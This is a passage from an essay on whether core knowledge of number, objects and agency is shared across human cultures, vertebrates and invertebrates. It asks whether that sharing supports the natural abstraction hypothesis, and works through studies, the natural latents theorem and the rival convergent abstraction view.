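In *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) asked 96 Tsimane adults to line up blocks marked with one to five dots. The experimenter put the block with three dots in the middle and handed over the others one at a time. American adults always arranged the blocks from fewest to most dots, going left to right. Tsimane adults and American preschoolers also tended to put them in order, but were about as likely to go from right to left.

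In a second experiment, 60 other Tsimane arranged pictures by number, size and age (for example, from unripe to rotten bananas) along three axes: left to right, up and down, and near to far. They had no preferred direction on any axis. The same person often ordered number in one direction and age in the opposite direction, which counts against the idea that all quantities share a single mental line.

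Pitt and colleagues conclude that people are not born with a left-to-right mapping. Their results rule out a strong bias in this task, but a sample of 96 is too small to exclude a weak one, such as 55% of people going from left to right. The first sample also had more schooling than we might expect of a group chosen for having little. This makes the missing bias more striking, because schooling should have encouraged one, yet only the most educated Tsimane showed any sign of it.

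*A left-to-right bias in number-space mapping across ages and cultures* (Eccher, Josserand and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why chicks and the Tsimane seem to differ. Himba adults, Italian preschoolers and Italian adults did two kinds of task. In the explicit task, they ordered cards showing one to ten dots. Only the Italian adults consistently went from left to right, which agrees with Pitt's result.

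In the implicit task, which did not ask anyone to arrange numbers in space, people saw 4, 12 or 36 squares in the middle of a screen, then a different number on the left or right. In one version, they pressed a central key only if the second set was smaller. All the groups did better on a combined score of speed and accuracy when the smaller set was on the left. In the other version, they pressed the key only if the second set was larger, and no group did reliably better when it was on the right.

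This missing half of the pattern is a serious problem because, when every target is a smaller set, an advantage for small sets on the left can't be distinguished from a general advantage on the left. Eccher's doctoral thesis, *Innate Predispositions in Numerosity Cognition* (2024), gives the average scores. For Himba adults tested in 2022, they imply an advantage for the left of roughly 4% with smaller sets and 3% with larger ones, though only the advantage with smaller sets was statistically significant. For those tested in 2021, the figures were about 11% and 1%. A general advantage on the left could therefore explain much of the result, especially in 2022.

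Eccher argues that this explanation is not enough, because people should then have done significantly better with larger sets on the left. She suggests that an advantage on the left and a link between number and space may both contribute. This is possible, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against a small effect. The squares also differed in total area, so the link could be between space and amount rather than number. The study's 2024 preprint was titled *A Universal Left-to-Right Bias in Number-Space Mapping across Ages and Cultures*, but the published paper's title leaves out "universal".

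#### What the bias might be

If the implicit bias is real, it may have little to do with a number line. One proposal is that the two halves of the brain respond differently to good and bad outcomes. A chick that has learned to find food behind five elements might treat two as a loss, which would engage the right half of its brain and draw its attention to the left. If so, the bias should reverse when fewer is better, as with predators. Another proposal is that the right half of the brain specialises in coarse visual patterns, such as a few large shapes, and the left half in fine ones. Pitt and colleagues also think such effects may explain the results from infants and animals.

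The two sides may therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Culture seems to determine how people arrange numbers when asked to, while the asymmetry of the brain may pull attention slightly to one side. Results from people who can read are consistent with this. In *Cultural factors weaken but do not reverse left-to-right spatial biases*, Lopiccolo and Chang (2021) compared readers of Arabic, which runs from right to left, with readers of English, and found that the Arabic readers had a weaker bias that still ran from left to right.

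A link between quantity and space can be useful without a direction, because a larger group of things usually takes up more room in every direction. Pitt and colleagues suggest that people learn a link without a direction from regularities like this, and that reading and counting later add one. The link would then reflect a feature of the world, while its direction would come from culture or the brain.

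Groups differ in how they space numbers along a line. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or linear?*, asked Mundurukú participants to place numbers on a line with marked ends. The participants spaced the numbers by ratio, putting one and two about as far apart as four and eight, whereas educated Western adults spaced small numbers evenly. Unschooled Yupno adults used only the two ends of the line. So people can understand numbers without thinking of them as evenly spaced points, or even as points along a line.

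### Chasing, fighting and playing

The most useful comparison for agency is between Germans and the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) had pairs of people in Berlin play a computer game. Each player moved an arrowhead around an empty screen with a particular intention, such as chasing or fighting, and both earned money if a third person recognised the intention. The experimenters kept the clearest recordings and showed them as moving dots to other people, who chose between two descriptions of each.

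The 23 Shuar adults chose correctly 79% of the time and the 40 German adults 80%. The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often mistaking other kinds of movement for play. The Shuar had almost never used computers, and many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen. The Germans therefore probably did not succeed only by recognising conventions from cartoons or video games. With samples this small, though, the true accuracies could differ by several percentage points.

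The test may not have required people to represent goals. Dots that chased each other moved about five times as fast as dots that followed each other, so people could have told these two apart by speed. A single cue like speed probably can't separate all four categories, but a combination of cues might. The Shuar language has a word for chasing, so its speakers already know what chasing is. The experiment shows that they and the Germans connect the same movements with the same intentions. German three-year-olds performed at chance, so the skill measured is not simply the early response to animacy cues that newborns share with chicks.

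Mundurukú volunteers easily saw which way dot figures were walking, and could do so from the movements of separate dots even without the overall shape. A similar cue seems to attract chicks to a scrambled dot figure of a hen. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* reports that Kreung villagers in Cambodia recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride in Western dot figures, but not love. Some intentions and emotions thus seem easy to read across cultures, while others may depend on local customs or on cues other than movement.

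### The missing evidence about objects

There is much less evidence about objects. None of these studies set out to test whether people without schooling complete partly hidden shapes or expect hidden things to persist and stay solid. The closest is the Mundurukú addition test, where people had to treat the dots as still there after they disappeared to estimate the total in the can. Those who had never been to school did this without difficulty. But the test did not include an impossible event or measure the limits of the object system.

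This gap may not matter much. Languages differ greatly in their number words, and societies differ in how much schooling they provide, but people everywhere handle solid things that persist when out of sight. Only controlled rearing can show what happens without that experience, so we can learn more about the origin of object permanence from the chicks raised in virtual worlds than from another group of adults.

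## Shared ancestry and the number of independent origins

Chicks, guppies, monkeys and children are all vertebrates. If an early vertebrate already expected hidden objects to persist, they could all have inherited that expectation from it, as they inherited a backbone, and their agreement would reflect a single origin. Premise 2 is that the core systems arose more than once, so testing it requires counting independent origins, not species.

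The word "convergence" can obscure this difference. Wentworth uses it when different learners end up with the same summaries, for whatever reason. Evolutionary biologists use it only for similar traits that arose separately, such as the wings of birds and bats. Chicks and human infants respond similarly in many tests, but this isn't enough to show convergence in the biologists' sense. Versace and Vallortigara suggest that vertebrates may share a neural mechanism for detecting living things, which they could have inherited. Agrillo (2012), in *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*, notes that mammals, birds and fish perform very similarly in number tasks, but considers it unclear whether this is due to common origin or convergence.

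### What one origin is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the count. Suppose someone gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and each independent origin of a core system is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the hypothesis after k independent origins are

odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 3ᵏ

| What three species represent | k | Odds | Probability |
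|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent origins | 3 | 11.6 | 0.92 |
| Two independent origins | 2 | 3.9 | 0.79 |
| One shared origin | 1 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The 0.3 and the factor of three are illustrative. Someone who treats three related species as independent counts one origin three times, and could move from 0.56 to 0.92 without any new evidence. The factor would be smaller if separate lineages had faced the same pressures, since they might then agree even if the hypothesis were false.

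The example slightly understates the evidence from inherited traits, because it ignores the fact that lineages kept them. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years, and lineages can lose traits they don't use, as some cave fish have lost their eyes. If both lineages kept a system for that long, it was probably useful in very different habitats. But a system can also survive because other parts of the brain have come to depend on it, so keeping a trait is weaker evidence than acquiring it independently.

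### Animals without backbones

The clearest place to look for a second origin is outside the vertebrates. According to *The Evolutionary History of Brains for Numbers* (Nieder, 2021), the branch that includes vertebrates split from the branch that includes insects, spiders and molluscs around 600 million years ago. Their last common ancestor most likely had no brain, so a system that needs one must have arisen separately on each branch.

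However, the genes that build brains are surprisingly similar on both branches. Systems that evolved separately could therefore share some inherited parts, which biologists call deep homology. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* leaves open whether the mechanisms that represent quantity share such parts.

#### Number in honeybees

Honeybees that have learned to choose by number can apply what they learned to new objects and new numbers, as Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013) report in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*. In the experiments they review, insects could not tell apart numbers greater than four. *Counting insects* compares this limit to the limit of the small-number system in infants and monkeys, and finds no evidence that insects have a separate system for large numbers.

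Later experiments complicate this. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* describes bees that learned to choose three dots and were better at telling three from two than three from four. Nieder takes effects of this kind as evidence of an approximate number system. But vertebrates sometimes show ratio effects with small sets too, so we can't tell from a test with four or fewer dots which system the bees used. Nieder also notes that bees usually learn one particular number or a fixed rule, whereas monkeys and crows can switch flexibly between numbers.

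Bees may also work out number in a different way. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* found that bumblebees inspect the items in a pattern one after another. If a different method led to the same variable, that would be encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about what learners represent and not how they compute it. But the bees would have to be tracking number itself and not something correlated with it, such as how long the inspection takes.

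*Counting insects* suggests that basic number abilities may come from how a brain organises what it senses into objects and keeps them in working memory. If so, the bee results are also indirect evidence that something like an object system arose separately in insects.

However, a shared trait can arise twice without reflecting the structure of the world. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues, 2022) reports that bees associate smaller numbers with the left and larger ones with the right, and that a number's place depends on which number the bees learned first. Rugani's group reported the same of chicks. If both results are right, the bias probably comes from how the two animals' brains work rather than from anything about numbers. So evidence for premise 2 is not necessarily evidence for premise 3.

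#### Quantity in cuttlefish

The evidence from cuttlefish is weaker. Nieder found only one study of number in cephalopods (the group that includes cuttlefish, squid and octopuses). In that study, young cuttlefish chose between groups of one to five live shrimps and preferred the larger group, but the larger group also contained more food.

Later experiments suggest that cuttlefish choose by the value of the food. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally preferred two shrimps to one. After six rounds in which they got a small reward for choosing one shrimp over none, they chose one over two. *Cuttlefish use the negation of dead prey to judge food value* reports that cuttlefish valued a live shrimp less when there was a dead one beside it, even though this made two shrimps. Cuttlefish clearly take quantity into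 account, but there is little reason to think they represent number as such.

#### Life-like motion in jumping spiders

De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, tested 60 spiders with dot figures like those used with chicks. They held each spider in place above a ball floating on air, so that when the spider tried to turn, it turned the ball instead. Two displays entered a screen from opposite sides. The spiders turned more towards randomly moving dots than towards either dots that moved like a walking spider or a scrambled version of that figure. They showed no preference between the walking spider and the scrambled one.

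Chicks and human newborns are likewise indifferent to scrambling, although they prefer life-like motion. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that the spiders had already recognised the life-like figure with their side eyes, so they turned their sharper front eyes towards the display they couldn't identify. The researchers think convergence is more likely than inheritance from a common ancestor, because sharp vision seems to have evolved separately in vertebrates and invertebrates.

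De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara (2024), in *Seeing life in the teeming world*, describe a follow-up in which the experimenters painted over some of the spiders' eyes. Spiders using only one pair of side eyes turned towards life-like motion, while those using only another pair had no preference. *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* proposes that the brain area connected to the first pair acts as a simple filter that responds only when neighbouring dots move coherently.

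If that is right, spiders can detect life-like motion without any idea that the moving object is alive. This is a plausible second origin for an animacy cue, but not for a concept of an agent. The same is true of praying mantises, which are more likely to stalk and attack objects that move lengthwise than sideways. Humans find lengthwise motion more life-like, but a mantis could use it just as a trigger for hunting.

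#### The gap for objects

Objects are the strongest case for premise 1, but they have the weakest evidence of a second origin. The best hint comes from *Portia africana*, a spider that eats other spiders. In an experiment Nieder describes, these spiders could see their prey only at the beginning and end of a chase. The spiders were more reluctant to approach if the number of prey had changed in between, even when the experimenters controlled for the prey's size and arrangement. They must have remembered something about the prey while it was out of sight, and may have expected it to still be there. But one experiment on number is weak evidence that object permanence arose separately in spiders.

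With the illustrative figures, the probability for objects therefore stays close to 0.56. For quantity, it rises to 0.79 if we count one origin in vertebrates and another in insects.

### Number neurons in two kinds of forebrain

The count would be higher still if the ability to represent number arose more than once among vertebrates. Researchers can look for signs of this in single brain cells. A number neuron fires most for one number of items, and less for numbers further from it. Monkeys have such neurons in the prefrontal and parietal areas of the cerebral cortex. Birds lack mammals' six-layered cortex, but crows have number neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a forebrain region that functions similarly to the prefrontal cortex.

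In *Number neurons in the nidopallium of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Mayer and colleagues (2022) looked for these neurons in chicks. The chicks first learned to watch a screen for mealworms, which arrived regardless of how many dots were on it. When the chicks were 8 to 12 days old, the experimenters showed them one to five dots while recording from 471 cells in the NCL. Some pictures kept the size of each dot the same across numbers, and others kept the total area or total perimeter the same. A cell counted as a number neuron if its activity depended on number but not detectably on the type of picture. About 11% of the cells qualified, compared with fewer than 1% when the experimenters shuffled the trials.

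| Animal, not trained on number | Brain area | Part of the embryo's forebrain it grows from | Share of number neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult monkeys | Prefrontal cortex | Dorsal pallium | 14% |
| Adult crows | NCL | Ventral pallium | 12% |
| Chicks aged 8 to 12 days | NCL | Ventral pallium | 11% |

In all three species, the neurons that respond most strongly to larger numbers also respond to a wider range of numbers. This would help to explain why larger sets are harder to tell apart.

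The chick neurons were not very precise, though. Only 9 of the 53 responded reliably more to their preferred number than to the numbers next to it. More than 60% preferred either one or five, the ends of the range. A cell that fired more as the number of dots increased would count as preferring five, and a cell that fired less would count as preferring one. Some of these cells may therefore signal "more" or "fewer" without representing a particular number.

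The chicks were untrained, but they had also lived in lit cages for a week and had already seen dots on the screen. Kobylkov and colleagues accept that this exposure alone could have tuned the cells. Lorenzi and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. Traces of recent brain activity suggested that these chicks detected changes in number mainly in the NCL and the visual Wulst, another forebrain region. This supports an early role for the NCL, but it doesn't show that single cells there already prefer particular numbers at hatching.

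#### Whether the circuits or the ability arose separately

The ancestors of chicks and crows separated about 70 million years ago. Kobylkov and colleagues therefore think that the number neurons in both birds probably have a common origin, in which case crows and chicks count as one independent origin. It is harder to say whether birds and monkeys count as one or two.

Güntürkün (2021), in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition*, explains that the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, is homologous in birds and mammals, but that the NCL is not homologous to the prefrontal cortex. Similarly, the wings of birds and bats are both forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor, but they became wings separately.

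Studies of cells and development partly support this picture. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* reports that circuits in the bird forebrain use classes of neurons that have no counterpart in the mammalian cortex. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) describes a study that found radical differences in how the two groups develop sensory circuits with similar functions. But AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution* reports that neurons that regulate brain activity are remarkably similar in birds, mice and reptiles, and that some neurons that transmit signals probably have a common origin. So the claim that these bird neurons have no mammalian counterpart may be too strong if applied to the whole forebrain.

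The brain areas that contain these number neurons therefore seem to have arisen separately in birds and mammals. The ability itself could still be older, because new brain areas can take over an existing function. Kobylkov and colleagues consider two hypotheses: number perception evolved several times, or all vertebrates inherited a core circuit for it. If they inherited it, we should find responses to quantity in older parts of the brain. There is some indirect evidence of such responses below the cortex in humans and in the midbrains of birds and zebrafish. Nieder describes an experiment in which zebrafish got used to seeing three dots and then saw nine. Activity increased in the pallium and in the thalamus, a deeper structure that both fish and mammals have.

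Both hypotheses could be partly right. Kobylkov and colleagues suggest that vertebrates may have inherited a circuit for amounts, such as total area, and that different groups later evolved more abstract representations of number. Researchers may also need to compare regions earlier in visual processing than the NCL. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a visual region of the pigeon's brain represents number. If birds extract number there, comparing the NCL with the prefrontal cortex could miss the most important step.

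Nieder thinks the ability to represent number arose separately in fish, birds and mammals, because amphibians and reptiles do badly in number tasks. In well-controlled tests, frogs have succeeded only with very small numbers, such as one against two. Turtles chose four slices of tomato over one 69% of the time, but scored 59% or less on closer comparisons. If the common ancestor of vertebrates could represent number, these animals' ancestors must have lost the ability.

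This argument is weaker than it looks. A single gain followed by losses in amphibians and turtles would take three changes, the same number as the three separate gains in Nieder's account. The turtles were also given a free-choice test, and Nieder considers success on such tests only suggestive. Failure is at least as hard to interpret, since the turtles might not have cared enough about the extra tomato. Kobylkov and colleagues include reptiles and amphibians among the animals that use an approximate number system. The current evidence doesn't settle whether vertebrates acquired their sense of number once or several times.

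Even several origins might be weaker evidence than the illustrative factor of three suggests. Kobylkov and colleagues mention artificial image-processing networks in which units that respond to number appeared without any training. If many visual circuits produce such units easily, their repeated appearance may be due more to the circuits than to the world.

### Whether the chick or its ancestors did the learning

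The natural abstraction hypothesis is about what learners come to use, so it matters who did the learning. The chicks that Wood and colleagues raised in an unnatural world kept their expectation despite seeing thousands of events that contradicted it, so they can't have learned it from those events.

Natural selection is a more likely source. Animals whose brains treated hidden objects as still existing may have left more offspring because they were better at finding food and tracking predators. Selection is a kind of learning, since a lineage accumulates information about the world over many generations. But if the lineage is the learner, we still have to count independent origins, because the ancestors of chicks and humans belonged to the same lineage until about 320 million years ago. Testing another thousand chicks would make us surer of what chicks do, but it would not add an origin.

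Evolution also differs from machine learning in its feedback. Training a machine to predict video makes its predictions more accurate, whereas natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce. Variables that help animals do this will often summarise the world well, but they don't have to.

Wood and colleagues call the chicks' expectation an inductive bias because it leads the chicks to conclusions that go beyond their data and limits what they can learn. This bias put the chicks at a disadvantage in the unnatural world, where a learner with no expectations about hidden objects could have learned where to look.

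#### Learning before hatching

The chicks may still have done some of the learning themselves, inside the egg. Wood and colleagues suggest that object-like waves of activity in the retina train the visual system. They cite simulations in which self-organising networks used similar waves and a similar learning rule to develop useful starting points for visual tasks. The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but not that it gives chicks object permanence.

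If the chicks learned about objects from retinal waves before hatching, their data came from their own retinas and not from objects. The waves may resemble moving objects because selection favoured the resemblance, or more simply because activity spreads between neighbouring cells, as a moving object passes through neighbouring places. One test would be to disrupt the waves before hatching and see whether the chicks still searched behind the correct screen. Even if the hypothesis is right, chicks and children could have inherited this way of learning from a common ancestor.

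#### The objection to calling it innate

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply the innate product of evolution, and so doesn't explain how it develops. Experience can shape even a preference that looks innate. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species soon after hatching, and Versace and Vallortigara describe experiments by Gilbert Gottlieb showing that this preference depends on the calls ducklings hear in the egg, including the calls they make themselves.

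Versace and Vallortigara point out that raising animals in controlled conditions can show that particular experiences are unnecessary, but not that an animal needs no experience at all. For example, a chick hatched in darkness has seen nothing, but it has moved, felt and heard things.

This objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "innate", but chicks still don't need to see one object hide another to expect hidden things to persist, even if we don't know where the expectation comes from. The objection is stronger against the assumption that whatever is present at hatching must be specified by genes. Embryos of different species might develop the same expectation because they have similar early experiences and respond to them in similar ways.

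### What each account implies for machines

If natural selection gave chicks object permanence, their success is no evidence either way about whether a machine could learn it from the amount of data an animal sees in a lifetime. The chicks may have failed to learn the unnatural rule because their bias was so strong, and what a machine without that bias learns should depend more on its data. It might learn to represent objects as lasting from ordinary video, but if it were trained only on Wood's unnatural world, it should predict that objects will reappear behind the wrong screen.

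The retinal-wave hypothesis makes the early stages of training more important. Wood and colleagues propose giving artificial networks a "prenatal" phase, in which they learn from wave-like patterns before being trained on images of the world, followed by a critical period that protects what they learned. If this worked, machines could acquire a bias towards lasting objects from very simple data. Machines trained in other ways might still acquire it, but the evidence from chicks would give us less reason to expect this.

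If Moore and Lewkowicz are right that we have to understand development first, a list of what newborns know is a poor guide to what machines will learn. A machine doesn't develop in an egg or womb, or grow a body while it learns. We would first need to know which parts of an animal's development produce each core system, and whether training on data can replace them.

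## Features of the world or likeness of the learners

If future experiments show that bees acquired a sense of number separately from vertebrates, ancestry will no longer explain why a bee and a child agree. The agreement could still come from similarities between the learners rather than from the structure of the world. Bees and children both find their way by sight, look for food and have brains that need energy to run. Learners that are alike in these ways might settle on the same variables even if other variables would have worked just as well. Premise 3 is that the structure of the world explains the agreement better than such similarities do.

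The most exact account of how the world could explain it comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*.

### Natural latents and their theorem

Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a model that explains these observations with a latent variable, Λ. Alice wants to know whether any model Bob uses must contain her variable in some form. The answer depends on two conditions.

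The first is mediation. For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, redundancy and mediation. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. It satisfies redundancy because a thermometer gives the same reading at either end. It satisfies mediation because someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing about the exact positions of the molecules at one end from the positions of those at the other.

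Each condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ satisfies mediation, and a constant satisfies redundancy because anyone can work it out from any observation. Meeting both is much harder, and for many pairs of observations no variable does.

The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let Λ satisfy mediation and R satisfy redundancy, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

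If Alice has a natural latent, it satisfies redundancy, meaning that she can recover it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Bob's variable satisfies mediation, because it explains everything that links X₁ to X₂. Alice's variable is therefore a function of Bob's. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, and the two differ only in their labels, like the same distance in metres and in cubits. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation, because Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's would have to be a function of whichever he used.

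Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits (a fair coin toss carries one bit). If mediation fails by at most ε₁ and redundancy by at most ε₂, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R. In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, so knowing the answer from one leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. The coin's bias therefore determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

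### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them.

The chicks that Wood and colleagues raised in an unnatural world fail the first requirement, because they did not search where their experience suggested. A learner that followed the same data would have made different predictions, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the learner's variables match the chicks'.

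A chick and a child who both expect hidden objects to persist meet the requirement, whether they learned this from similar events or inherited it from a common ancestor. The theorem derives agreement about variables from agreement about predictions. It does not show where the agreement about predictions came from, which is the main question for premise 3.

A learner can also have enough information to compute a variable without representing or using it. If Bob's latent is a full recording of X₁, like a video camera's, we can compute an object's shape from it, but nothing in Bob needs to represent the shape. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners will still tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another will tend to use it. It is also the largest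 variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that has to cope with losing any single input will tend to track it. This seems plausible, but it depends on the learner having limited capacity and unreliable inputs.

### A toy behind a screen

We can apply the two conditions to an event like those that chicks and infants saw. Let X₁ be a one-second glimpse of a rigid toy sliding towards a screen, and X₂ a one-second glimpse of it after it comes out from behind the screen. The candidate for Λ is the toy's shape, colour and path.

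If nothing touches the toy and it slides without slowing, its position at time t is x₀ + vt, where x₀ is its starting point and v its speed. Each glimpse shows a position and a speed, which are enough to work out x₀ and v and so the whole path. The path therefore satisfies redundancy, though predictions from a glimpse get less accurate the longer the toy is hidden. If a glimpse gives the position with a standard error of 1 cm and the speed with a standard error of 0.5 cm per second, the standard error of the predicted position is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 cm, after four seconds and about 15 cm after 30 seconds.

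| Feature | Recoverable from either glimpse alone? | Needed to explain what the glimpses share? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes, unless the toy turns and shows another side | Yes |
| Colour | Yes, in steady light | Yes |
| Path | Yes, if the gap is short and nothing hits the toy | Yes |
| Brightness of the room | Yes | Yes, though it is not a feature of the toy |
| Flicker in the image | No | No |

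Mediation requires Λ to include everything the glimpses have in common, even the lighting, while redundancy requires it to leave out anything missing from even one glimpse. The same short list of properties comes close to satisfying both conditions for a rigid body on a clear path. If the object is a heap of sand that slumps behind the screen, shape is no longer on that list.

This is the best case for premise 3. Cohesion keeps the toy's shape the same in both glimpses, and continuity keeps its path predictable. These two properties help define an object for an infant, and they are also what make a natural latent possible here. Solidity involves a second object, which the example leaves out.

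Other features of the object system have no such explanation. Colour satisfies redundancy about as well as shape does, yet infants did not seem to notice when experimenters swapped Elmo dolls for Ernie dolls. A fifth toy has as good a natural latent as the first, but the system tracks only three or four. These limits must come from the learner. This is a problem for the whole argument, because shared limits are also the best evidence that two species have the same system. The more premise 1 relies on them, the more it supports the likeness of the learners over the structure of the world.

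The theorem only partly covers object permanence. It guarantees that a learner keeps information about the toy's shape and path while the toy is hidden, but not that the learner believes the toy still exists. Someone could believe that the toy stops existing behind the screen and that an identical toy appears on the other side at the right moment. They would need the same information and would predict both glimpses correctly. To tell the two beliefs apart, we would need a third observation, such as the sound of the hidden toy hitting something.

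### Number and goals fit less well

Suppose 20 geese fly behind a hill and come out on the other side. Anyone who counts them gets 20 both times, so their number satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two views also share the size of the geese, their spacing and their direction. By the theorem, any variable that explains everything the two views share must determine the number of geese. It must also determine whether that number is even and roughly how much sky the geese cover, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer number over amount, which experimenters have found hard to separate in chicks. Number also depends on the choice of unit, since 20 geese are also 40 wings and one flock.

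Approximate number fits the idea of a natural abstraction less well than exact number does. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, estimates from two independent glimpses of the same 20 geese would differ by four or five on average. The two glimpses share the exact number, but no animal in the experiments above, and not every human adult, seems to represent the exact number of a large set.

Goals raise different problems, the first being that a single glimpse of a cat crossing the kitchen does not reveal that it wants the fish on the shelf. Infants in Csibra's experiment seemed to attribute a goal to a box only after they had seen it go round both sides of an obstacle. Wentworth and Lorell meet a similar difficulty with a biased die, since one roll reveals little about the bias. They solve it by treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as another. Two long stretches of the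 cat's behaviour might each reveal its goal in the same way, but the goal, unlike the die's bias, can change between them, since the cat no longer wants the fish once it has eaten. The cat's strength, habits and beliefs also link what it does at different times, so the goal alone does not satisfy mediation.

Objects therefore fit the conditions best, and goals fit them worst. The evidence for premise 1 is also better for objects than for agents, as we would expect if features of the world explained why species share core knowledge. But agents are also harder to test, and with so few cases the match between the conditions and the evidence could easily be luck.

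### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, presents the rival view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. He starts with sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles), which had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast through water. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look nothing like sharks. So a body can solve a physical problem well and still depend on an accident of the animal's evolutionary history.

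Kulveit thinks abstractions work the same way. Besides similar data and pressures, he thinks learners are more likely to converge if they try to do similar things and have few good solutions available. Some data are common to all learners because they share the same physics. Other data depend on the learner's scale (people deal mostly with things of around a metre, a second and a kilogram), its senses, or whether it has access to human language.

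Objects are near the universal end of the spectrum. Kulveit estimates that an atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough to predict its behavior. He expects even aliens to use arithmetic and an approximate notion of objects, but to have categories like solid objects, containers and agents only if they also live at a similar scale and act in similar surroundings.

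Kulveit accepts that natural latents are one important source of agreement, but denies that agreement alone shows an abstraction to be a feature of the world. He also expects some agreement to be fragile, as when image classifiers and people both recognise an apple in a picture until someone alters the picture very slightly. One reader replied that wings that evolved separately and the physical laws that make flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. That is true of wings, but it leaves open how much of any given abstraction comes from the physical world and how much from similarities between the learners.

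Testing more vertebrates can't answer this. Chicks, guppies, monkeys and children rely mostly on sight, deal with things from a few millimetres to a few metres across, and have to find food and avoid predators. Both hypotheses predict that they will agree. Both would also predict about equally well that lizards search for hidden objects, so finding that they do would hardly change the odds in the earlier probability example. This holds even if lizards evolved the ability independently, so counting independent origins does not solve the problem. Bees and jumping spiders are somewhat more useful because they have different eyes and much smaller bodies, but they too look for food by sight.

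### Why number might depend on ratio

Fish, bees, birds and people often find two quantities harder to tell apart as their ratio gets closer to one. This may be a by-product of using limited capacity well (efficient coding) rather than a shared discovery about number. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) summarises this explanation.

Suppose a brain has ten internal levels with which to represent sets of 1 to 100 things. A level that rarely comes up is mostly wasted, so the levels carry the most information if each comes up equally often. Suppose also that small sets are more common than large ones, with the probability of a set of size s proportional to 1/s. A set is then as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 10 and 20. To share the sets out equally, the levels must end at about 1.6, 2.5, 4, 6.3, 10, 16, 25, 40, 63 and 100, each about 1.6 times the one before.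 With many fine levels, the internal scale becomes

r(s) = ∫ ds/s = ln s

Suppose the brain can tell two sets apart only when their positions on this scale differ by more than a fixed amount. Then ln s₂ − ln s₁ must exceed that amount, so the ratio s₂/s₁ must exceed a fixed value, a pattern known as Weber's law. If every size up to 100 were equally common, the levels would instead be ten apart, and 5 and 15 would be no easier to tell apart than 85 and 95.

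Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, work this out for populations of noisy neurons. They use how often each value occurs to derive the best allocation of neurons, and then the limits that allocation places on telling values apart. Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, derive the same law from very general design principles. They expect it to hold for time and number as well as the senses, but not for circular quantities such as the direction an animal's head is facing.

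The explanation depends on how common each size is in the world and on the learner's limited capacity. Both could apply to a bee, a chick and a person without any shared inheritance. Their shared pattern would then be weak evidence about whether number is a natural latent, since the same derivation works for brightness or weight.

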